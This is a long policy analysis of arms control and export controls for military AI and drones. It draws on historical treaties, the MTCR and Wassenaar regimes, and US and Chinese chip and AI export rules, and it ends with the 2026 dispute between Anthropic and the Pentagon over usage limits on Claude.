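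These conditions are harder to use for predicting which limits will work. The law allows a soldier to kill an enemy with a rifle but not to blind one permanently with a laser, and Scharre and Lamberth concede that such distinctions are "not always logical". They also derived the conditions from the same cases the conditions are meant to explain. They find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, and that fear of retaliation matters much more.

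### When inspection costs more than the deal is worth

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though building up on both sides often leaves them no safer and an agreement would save money. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors may see more than the agreement requires.

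Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 by secretly breaking an agreement if nobody notices, and loses 20 if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average gain from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which is zero when *p* is one third and positive when *p* is lower. Now suppose that inspections strict enough to raise the chance of detection to one third would also expose secrets worth 6, such as weak points in the state's air defences. If the agreement is worth only 4 to the state, accepting those inspections would leave it 2 worse off, so it refuses. Looser inspections would expose fewer secrets but make cheating worthwhile, so the two governments reach no agreement even if neither intended to cheat.

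Small changes can make the deal acceptable. Suppose exposure rises in proportion to the share of violations that inspectors catch. If the other side's satellites already detect one violation in five, inspectors need to catch only one in six of the rest to bring the total to one third. The state then loses 3 from exposed secrets, and it accepts. Even without satellites, the state would accept if cheating gained only 5, because inspectors would need to catch only one violation in five and the state would lose 3.6. For a similar reason, Coe and Vaynman expect a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, since a few hidden bombs would matter less.

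In their formal model, exposing secrets is also dangerous because the inspecting state might use them to attack or to build better weapons, and it cannot credibly promise not to. A neutral inspector who reported only whether the inspected state was complying could solve this problem if both sides trusted the inspector. Iraq had reason to distrust inspectors because the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Thorough inspections would also have exposed Saddam Hussein's personal security, because the Special Security Office that protected him also hid weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

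The trade-off also explains why the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft between the world wars. In 1922 Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States capped their fleets of large warships without inspections. Spies and reporters could see a battleship during the years it took to build. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had in stock.

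A drone's hidden approval setting resembles the aircraft factory more than the battleship. Another difficulty is that Coe and Vaynman assume a state can arm only modestly before its rival reacts, which fits shipbuilding better than a drone fleet whose software can be changed overnight.

### How widely people use the technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask what makes inspection so revealing. They examined 24 military technologies, dividing some into periods, and assessed how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely if the two uses look alike, and they will learn about much else if the technology is widely used.

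| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or no inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones after 2006: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of many uses and poor visibility a "dead zone". Of the technologies they place there, only biology has an arms control agreement, and that treaty has no inspections. They expect AI to join this group because its military and civilian forms look alike and revealing one algorithm could expose many other systems.

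Vaynman and Volpe's evidence on AI is less direct than their conclusion suggests. The 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and AI is mostly of that kind. They also count the absence of limits on motor vehicles as strong support for the theory, though governments may have had little interest in limiting them. The theory is therefore a good reason to doubt a general limit on military AI, but a weaker reason to doubt a rule about a particular AI weapon.

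A technology can also become harder to limit while negotiators wait for it to mature. Military drones were easy to recognise until about 2006, before cheap commercial models spread.

### Bullets and blinding lasers

In 1899 delegates in The Hague banned three new weapons: shells filled with gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand in the body. Only the ban on expanding bullets kept its weapon off the battlefield. Police forces prefer these bullets because they stop an attacker and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. The United States never signed the ban and has used the bullets in hostage rescues, but most armies do not use them.

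Governments could likewise leave civilian uses of autonomy alone and forbid one use in war, but violations may be harder to prove. An expanding bullet found in a wound shows that somebody broke the rule, while a wrecked drone may look the same whether or not a person approved the attack.

Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had fielded them, which is a precedent for acting early. The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban that defines a weapon by its purpose is less likely to become outdated than one that lists technical features. A ban on autonomous weapons designed to hunt people could use similar wording.

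But the ban on blinding lasers took little away from armies, because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Remotely controlled drones are a poorer substitute for autonomous ones, because jamming can defeat them. It is also late to ban autonomous drones before armies adopt them, since drones in Ukraine can already finish an attack without a radio link.

### Submarines and the duty to stay in contact

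The rules for capturing merchant ships required a submarine to give warning and ensure the crew's safety. Navies found that a submarine that surfaced to give the warning was an easy target. It also had no room for the merchant crew.

German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in February 1915 and began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. Governments nevertheless repeated the old rules in treaties of 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow them, but he relaxed the order within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

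A rule that drones must contact an operator before every attack could fail in the same way as the rule that submarines must surface to warn merchant ships. Merchant captains rammed submarines that surfaced, and an enemy that knew the drone rule would jam the link. The side that obeyed would lose drones and gain nothing, unless the enemy also obeyed and its drones were equally easy to jam.

### Germs, gas and missiles

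The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most discouraging precedent for software. Biological agents are microscopic, and the equipment for making them also has peaceful uses. The Soviet Union signed the convention while running a secret weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. The convention still has value, because most states have not pursued biological weapons and a long-standing disgust at poison supports the ban. An AI ban without inspections might similarly restrain governments that expect little from the weapon, but it would leave them exposed to governments that expect more from it.

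Inspections did much to limit chemical weapons. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of the stocks declared by members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and the last declared stocks were destroyed in 2023. Vaynman and Volpe note that only specialised units handled these weapons, so inspectors learned little about the rest of an army. Chemical companies had more secrets to protect and pressed for limits on the inspections. AI suppliers could bargain for similar protection, but armies use AI in many ordinary units, and software is easy to copy. Inspections also did not stop Syria, which used gas both before and after joining the convention, against people who could not retaliate with gas.

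The US-Soviet missile treaties give more reason for hope, because they show that an agreement that is out of reach at first can later become possible. In 1964 the two governments discussed a freeze on missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked for inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to freeze the number of launchers.

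Coe and Vaynman attribute this change to better satellites. In her later work with Volpe, Vaynman gives more importance to the rockets themselves, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised how different they had become. Both explanations are plausible, but the second matters more for AI because governments could deliberately make weapons easier to tell apart. For example, a navy could build its remotely controlled patrol boats without the processors that autonomous attack requires, though it would give up the option of upgrading them quickly.

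Negotiators can also redesign inspections to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised it could not accept such visits at its own sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections, in which a sensor at a Soviet factory could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military's secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

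These treaties needed only two parties, which is the feature least likely to carry over to military AI. The United States left the treaty on missile defences because of missiles in Iran and North Korea, and Russia complained that the 1987 treaty left China free to build missiles that Russia could not. Many more countries make armed drones. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can obtain a technology and one defection encourages others.

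### Maas's case for the nuclear precedent

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, takes a more hopeful view of nuclear history. He argues that norms backed by institutions can slow or counter the spread of a weapon. Many officials in the 1960s expected far more nuclear-armed states than the nine that exist today. He also thinks organised groups of experts can prompt governments to act, as the Pugwash scientists tried to do on nuclear testing.

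He also warns that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that eventually occur in complex, tightly connected systems however careful their operators are. If he is right, a promise of human control will not prevent every disaster, and governments have a shared reason to keep some systems out of service.

Critics reply that nuclear weapons were unusually easy to isolate. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted inspections of their reactors because these revealed little about their tanks, ships or aircraft. AI inspections would not have that advantage. Fujimoto and Benz, who also favour learning from nuclear arms control, repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's warning that AI is digital and may advance faster than diplomats can negotiate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that governments probably won't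 tolerate checks on AI as costly as those on nuclear weapons, although this could change if they came to fear AI more.

Nuclear arms control has also weakened. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that several treaties have collapsed even as people look to them for ideas about AI, and that some observers consider the comparison a distraction. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that opposed political aims make meaningful arms control impossible, because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to stabilise.

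Trachtenberg's argument would also seem to rule out the Cold War agreements, whose parties had opposed aims. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful agreements served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and one side's advantage. Rivals therefore do not need to share aims, but each must expect to gain something. Maas's case is sound on norms and experts, but it offers no substitute for the production of enriched uranium or plutonium, the physical bottleneck that nuclear inspectors could monitor.

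### Which uses of military AI could states limit?

The table applies Scharre and Lamberth's six conditions to six possible limits. A score of 0 counts against a limit and 2 favours it. The scores are rough judgements.

| Possible limit | Little military value lost | Horror or danger | Clear line | Forces can obey | Rivals can check | Few states needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for uncrewed craft near rival forces in peacetime | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
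| No machine decision to launch nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| A cap on drone swarms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| No autonomous attack after a drone loses its link | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Limits on decision-support systems | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The order is fairly stable when the weights change. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor, and doubling its weight ties nuclear launch with peacetime encounters but changes no other position. Doubling the weight of checking leaves the order unchanged.

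Rivals can directly observe each other's behaviour in peacetime encounters, and two states are enough to start managing it. Vaynman and Volpe similarly recommend managing behaviour where governments cannot limit capabilities. But a rival can respond only after a violation, which is tolerable if the violation is a close pass and much less so if it is a surprise attack.

**Nuclear launch.** A promise that humans will make the decision to launch is almost impossible to check, but it needs less checking than most because leaders have little wish to break it. The 2024 statement by China and the United States included no provision for checks, which fits this reasoning. Leaders would be more tempted to break the promise if they feared that a first strike could kill them before they gave an order. The line between human and machine decisions is less clear when software advises leaders or interprets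 warnings of an attack.

Weapons that target people provoke more horror than any other military use of AI outside the nuclear field, and a ban on them could follow the wording of the ban on blinding lasers. It would have to specify whether a lorry full of soldiers counts as a vehicle or a group of people. Dozens of armed forces would have to take part, and an army that had given up the weapon would be worse off when infantry attacked it.

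A cap on drone swarms could limit the number of drones in the air at once, but it would not cover those in storage, and a commander who expects to be outnumbered will want more drones. A cap would be more likely to succeed as a peacetime rule for exercises near a border than as a limit on stocks.

**Attacks after a lost link.** This limit resembles the submarine rules most closely, because the enemy can make obedience costly whenever it likes.

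**Decision support.** Software that ranks targets may contribute to more deaths than any autonomous weapon, but it runs on ordinary computers alongside programs for supply and intelligence. Negotiators would struggle to define where advice becomes a decision. They could require officers to spend a minimum time reviewing each target, but commanders under fire would be tempted to shorten it, and a rival would not know if they did. A government worried about such software can do more through orders to its own forces than through a treaty, because its own investigators can read the software's logs.

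## Can export controls slow the spread of military drones and AI?

States that cannot agree to limit their own weapons can still refuse to sell them. A single government can impose an export control without a promise from the buyer or an inspection of the buyer's forces. But the control works only while the buyer has no other good supplier. Buyers of armed drones have had several to choose from since about 2011, and much AI software is free to download. The most advanced computer chips are the main exception, because very few companies can design or make them.

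### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

Seven industrial powers set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. It now has 35 members, including Russia and Turkey but not China, Iran or Israel. *Deemed Exports FAQs*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports, explains the regime's two categories. Category I covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to requests to export them. Category II covers those with the same range but a smaller payload, and officials judge these requests case by case.

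The table applies these thresholds to approximate published figures for five drones.

| Drone | Payload | Range | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | 1,700 kg | Over 1,800 km | I |
| Wing Loong II (China) | 480 kg | Well over 300 km | II |
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkey) | 150 kg | Well over 300 km | II |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | 50 kg | Over 1,000 km | II |
| Small attack quadcopter, as used in Ukraine | A few kg | 10 to 20 km | Neither |

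China is not a member but has said that it will observe the guidelines, which may be why the Wing Loong II's payload is just under 500 kilograms. Range and payload are sensible measures of how well an aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon, but they don't show whether a person or software chooses the target. As a result, the strictest category includes the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft, but no category covers a swarm of quadcopters that find and attack targets on their own.

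American officials had long wanted to sell Reapers more freely. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat some Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The speed limit kept most cruise missiles under the old rule. Washington had made a similar proposal in 2018. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) gives the account of the State Department official responsible for the change. The United States could act alone because the MTCR's guidelines are political commitments that each member applies through its own law. In Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described "great and widespread opposition" among America's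 closest allies. President Biden nevertheless kept the policy.

In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began reviewing large drones as if they were fighter aircraft. China Daily (2025) reported that this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes an American official as saying that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The United Arab Emirates was still struggling to buy advanced American drones five years after the first change, so the presumption of denial can't have been the only obstacle. The Washington Institute (2025), which welcomed the second change, noted that nobody had yet explained which drones the United States would sell to whom.

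### The Wassenaar lists and Russia's veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers a much wider range of goods. Its members agreed on it in December 1995 to replace COCOM, the Western group that restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries during the Cold War, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. They keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. The second list includes civilian drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for an hour or more, so it leaves out many of the cheap quadcopters that armies now buy.

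COCOM's members could block each other's sales, while Wassenaar's 42 members each decide on their own export licences. They must still agree unanimously on any change to the control lists. Russia has been a member from the start, so since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 the others have had to seek its consent to controls partly aimed at it. SIPRI reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the lists. Russia has also been blocking new members, among them Montenegro, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

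The Wassenaar Arrangement still works in part. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members updated the lists again that year. Presumably Russia does not mind the changes that pass.

### The 2016 declaration on armed drones

The United States also tried a political commitment on drones, seven years before its declaration on military AI. On 5 October 2016 the State Department published a joint declaration with 44 countries on the export and use of armed drones. It had five principles: international law applies to the use of armed drones, exports should be responsible, exporters should consider whether a buyer has kept its past obligations, states should be open about their sales, and they should keep discussing these issues.

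*U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) reports that the number of countries endorsing the declaration rose to 48 within the month, and Amnesty International (2023) gives a later figure of 53. But China and Israel, which were already major suppliers, did not endorse it, nor did Russia, France or Brazil. Lawfare predicted at the time that the declaration would have little effect on the spread of drones and might hinder American sales.

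The endorsers meant the text to be a first step towards detailed international standards. Amnesty and other campaigners asked for a drafting process that included communities affected by drone strikes. UNIDIR's *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) looked at forums that could take on the work, including the UN General Assembly's First Committee. There appears to be no public record that the standards were finished. The endorsers of the 2023 Political Declaration also planned follow-up work that seems to have lapsed after a change of US president, so the weakness is probably the reliance on the United States to keep the meetings going.

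### Who supplied the drones

*Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011. In the next nine years 18 more countries acquired them, 11 of which bought from China. Once China began to export, autocracies became more likely than democracies to obtain armed drones. The timing fits the view that American restraint left demand unmet until China supplied it. Some of these buyers might have chosen China anyway for its lower prices and lack of political conditions, so the study does not prove that a looser American policy would have led them to buy from the United States.

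Export controls work less well when there are more suppliers. If each supplier independently turned down four buyers in five (an invented figure), a buyer with one possible supplier would go without 80 per cent of the time, a buyer with three 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), and a buyer with eight only 17 per cent. The MTCR had its best results when there were few suppliers. Argentina, for example, abandoned its Condor II ballistic missile in the early 1990s after members cut off technology and pressured its government.

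Turkey kept exporting its TB2 drone after Canada withheld an important part. Canada suspended exports of the drone's camera turret in October 2020, after Azerbaijan had used the TB2 against Armenian forces, and cancelled the permits the next April. Baykar, the manufacturer, turned to a turret from the Turkish company Aselsan. More than 30 countries have since ordered the TB2. The refusal may have delayed Baykar and reduced quality somewhat, but it also left Turkey with a supplier that Canada cannot control.

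Iran built its drone industry under much heavier restrictions. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined Iranian drones and a munition recovered in Ukraine in 2022 and found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. Companies based in the United States made 82 per cent of the parts. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics that pass through several distributors before anyone puts them in a weapon. Russia now builds its own version of the Shahed-136 in large numbers. Its membership of the MTCR and Wassenaar did little to stop it getting the design from Iran, which belongs to neither.

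Armed groups can carry out attacks with consumer drones, as the Islamic State did in Iraq in 2016 and 2017 when it dropped grenades from quadcopters. Both armies in Ukraine rely on Chinese motors, batteries and cameras for their small drones, so China may be the one state whose controls could seriously disrupt the supply. It began to require licences for some drones and parts in September 2023. Ukrainian manufacturers complained of delays and higher prices, and started making more of the parts themselves.

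### Why AI fits these lists badly

An engineer who wants to give a foreign army software that recognises tanks can download a free image-recognition model, train it further on pictures of tanks and email the result. The file, a few hundred megabytes in size, crosses the border in minutes without a customs check. The email may well be illegal, since export rules in Wassenaar countries cover software specially designed for weapons and apply to electronic transfers as well as shipments. But a government usually learns of such an email only if somebody reports it or investigators are already reading the engineer's messages.

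Wassenaar's export controls do not cover open-weight models, because its lists exempt software and technology in the public domain and the developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Withdrawing the exemption would do little about models that are already public, because nobody could recall the copies. The other inputs an engineer needs are also mostly civilian: a camera, a small processor, photographs and knowledge from university courses. A licensing rule broad enough to cover all of these would also apply to phone makers and camera companies.

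In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly by requiring licences to export those of the most capable closed models. It exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule that contained this control. It formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the new chip rules, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

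### Chips as the exception

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, takes thousands of advanced chips. Most of these chips are designed by a few American companies and made in Taiwan. Because they are physical objects, exporters have to ship them and officials can count them. These features have also led researchers to propose using chips to verify AI agreements. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

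American export rules for AI chips depend on the chips' performance. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. More powerful chips stayed under the presumption of denial. Military users remain excluded, and an exporter of H200s has to certify that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers, that the buyer screens its remote users, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips.

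Few of the AI chips that the United States approved for China arrived at first. From December 2025 to May 2026 American officials approved the sale of over 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, but the official records, which a House committee made public, list the chips as approved and not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that a senior commerce official told Congress in July that very few H200s had arrived. One reason was that Beijing let H200s in only under its own case-by-case import licences, and ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

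Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why or for how long, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Smugglers have also brought AI chips into China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached the country illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the scale of the smuggling. The best-known current case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026),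 the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that June. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

A Chinese company can also rent American chips in a data centre abroad without breaking the rules on shipments. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Russia or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

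"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre could still rent out roughly 760 of them to Chinese customers. Those chips could do a lot of military analysis but are far too few to train a leading model quickly. A customer could also split its work among unconnected data centres, though training one model across them would be slow. Data centres that already exceed the threshold for such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to measure the effect.

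These measures do little to slow the spread of small drones. The Nvidia processor in Russia's V2U drone is far weaker than the chips these rules cover, and it reached Russia although American sanctions already forbid its sale there.

### What China would withhold

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated purpose was to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. Exporters had to register certain transfers from that day, although the rules were not yet final. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that by 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly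 and license them abroad.

| | US chip rules, November 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | Advanced chips and the computing power they provide | AI technology, including restricted technology inside models |
| Use over the internet | Needs a licence above a threshold | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public | No control on model weights | Exempt |
| Military use | Excluded from the easier H200 policy | Ban on exporting core technology of AI agents that serve national defence |

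The US and Chinese governments treat online access differently because they have different things to protect. A customer who rents a chip remotely gets nearly everything the chip can do, so Washington has to control remote access as well as chip exports. Beijing has less reason to restrict online use of Chinese models, because users get answers but not the weights, and the Chinese company keeps the revenue.

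The state newspaper Global Times reported the ban on defence agents in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would protect China's military secrets but would not commit China to restraint, because the draft catalogue covers technologies and does not stop China from selling finished drones. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final version appeared to be public by early December.

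### Time, leverage and talks

Supporters argue that export controls delay the spread of military technology, and the case is good for chips. AsiaOne credits American controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Chinese rivals, though it adds that the rivals are finding workarounds. A delay is useful only if a government takes advantage of it, for example to test its own systems or negotiate. For armed drones the delay is mostly over, and CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that the United States should now see the spread of its own drones and missiles to selected partners as part of the solution. That might win back some buyers, but it would also put more armed drones into circulation, and other suppliers could cite it to justify their own sales.

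Opponents say that export controls push buyers to become independent of the seller. Aselsan's turret is evidence for this, as is China's reluctance to allow imports of H200 chips while its own chipmakers were growing. However, Beijing had reasons to want its own chip industry long before 2022. American controls probably sped up its efforts, and may also have made the chips it produced worse and more expensive for some years.

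Export controls are hard to use as leverage in negotiations. Trump allowed H200 sales after a summit with Xi in 2025, so China has reason to think it can bargain the controls away. But a government cannot both trade a control for concessions and insist that national security requires it. Negotiations can also weaken enforcement. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

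Evidence is mixed on whether export controls harm talks. Chinese complaints about technology restrictions dominated the failed Geneva meeting of 2024. But the remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and according to Bessent they still reached an understanding on military AI. It may have helped that American negotiators had kept chip controls out of their September proposal for an incident channel. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought in October that Washington might soon respond to China's draft with its own restrictions.

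### From shared lists to national ones

Coordination among all the main suppliers is giving way to national controls, some of which allies copy from each other. SIPRI reports that after Russia's vetoes, the EU and a growing number of states adopted controls on items that Wassenaar members had discussed but could not agree to list. In January 2024, American and European officials talked about excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea that WorldECR (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". The parallel national lists already allow states to coordinate some controls without Russia's consent.

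National control lists are quicker to write than a list that requires consensus, but exporters can exploit any differences between them, and allies may not want the same controls. The United States has changed its drone export policy twice without the MTCR's agreement, and US senators have proposed forcing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that chip factories cannot easily replace, so Washington needs cooperation from those two governments more than it needs another plenary meeting of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

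## Can rules for military AI be extended to general-purpose frontier models?

Armed forces now get frontier models from the same companies that supply banks and schools. The Political Declaration and the A Coruña text suit products that engineers build and test for a military purpose and then change only occasionally. But a frontier model has no single purpose, its maker replaces it every few months, and soldiers and civilians use much the same version.

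### One model, three jobs

An army headquarters might use one model to plan supply routes, summarise intercepted messages and write code for the ground station that controls its drones. The Political Declaration asks for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them, so each job needs its own test.

| Job | A serious failure | A possible test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
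| Planning | The route crosses a bridge too weak for the trucks | Past problems with known answers | Situations that no past problem resembles |
| Intelligence | The summary omits a message saying that a building is a school | Comparison with analysts' own summaries | New slang, or messages written to mislead the model |
| Coding | The ground station drops an order to stop | Ordinary software tests and review | Rare faults |

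Coding fits the existing rules best, because engineers can examine the finished code whoever or whatever wrote it. The other two jobs require tests of the model itself. If a ministry defined 20 uses and ran 3,000 trials for each, and a specialist spent five minutes judging each result, the judging would take 5,000 hours, or a month's work for nearly 30 people. A large military could supply those people. But it would have to repeat most of the work for each new version, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release.

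Keeping people to the 20 uses is harder. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, who says "I'll use it for anything I can" and refuses to look at staff work that has not been through AI at least once. This may be harmless for office memos, but testers cannot prepare for every possible use. A ministry could instead set rules by task, leaving routine writing unrestricted and requiring a specific test before a model's output goes into a target list or a weapon.

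The Declaration also asks for methods and data that defence personnel can audit. With a frontier model, the evidence is split between the company, which knows how it trained the model, and the military, which knows what its staff asked. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, describes such an arrangement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic does not supervise the tests and cannot see the prompts that military users enter later. If a summary left out the school, investigators would need records from both organisations, so a contract would have to require both to keep them.

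### Separate rules for civilian and military AI

UN bodies handle civilian and military AI separately. The General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, in March 2024, covers only systems "in the non-military domain". The scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that the Assembly set up in 2025 also cover only non-military AI, while the First Committee deals with military AI. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention also exempt defence.

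The separation makes civilian rules easier to agree on, because governments don't have to discuss their weapons. But it leaves a gap when one company supplies both markets. Anthropic makes a version called Claude Gov for national security customers, which has fewer restrictions on use than the commercial model. Claude Gov's monitoring software scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A regulator who tested only the commercial model would learn little about how Claude Gov behaves.

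### Limits in a company's terms

Where governments have no rules for these models, a company's usage policy may be the most specific limit in force. Companies can change these policies quickly. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Policies also do little to restrict use once a company has published a model's weights. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool based on one of them.

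American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

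Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The district court later pointed out that the threat to invoke the Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the threat to declare it a supply chain risk treated it as a danger to national security.

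Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

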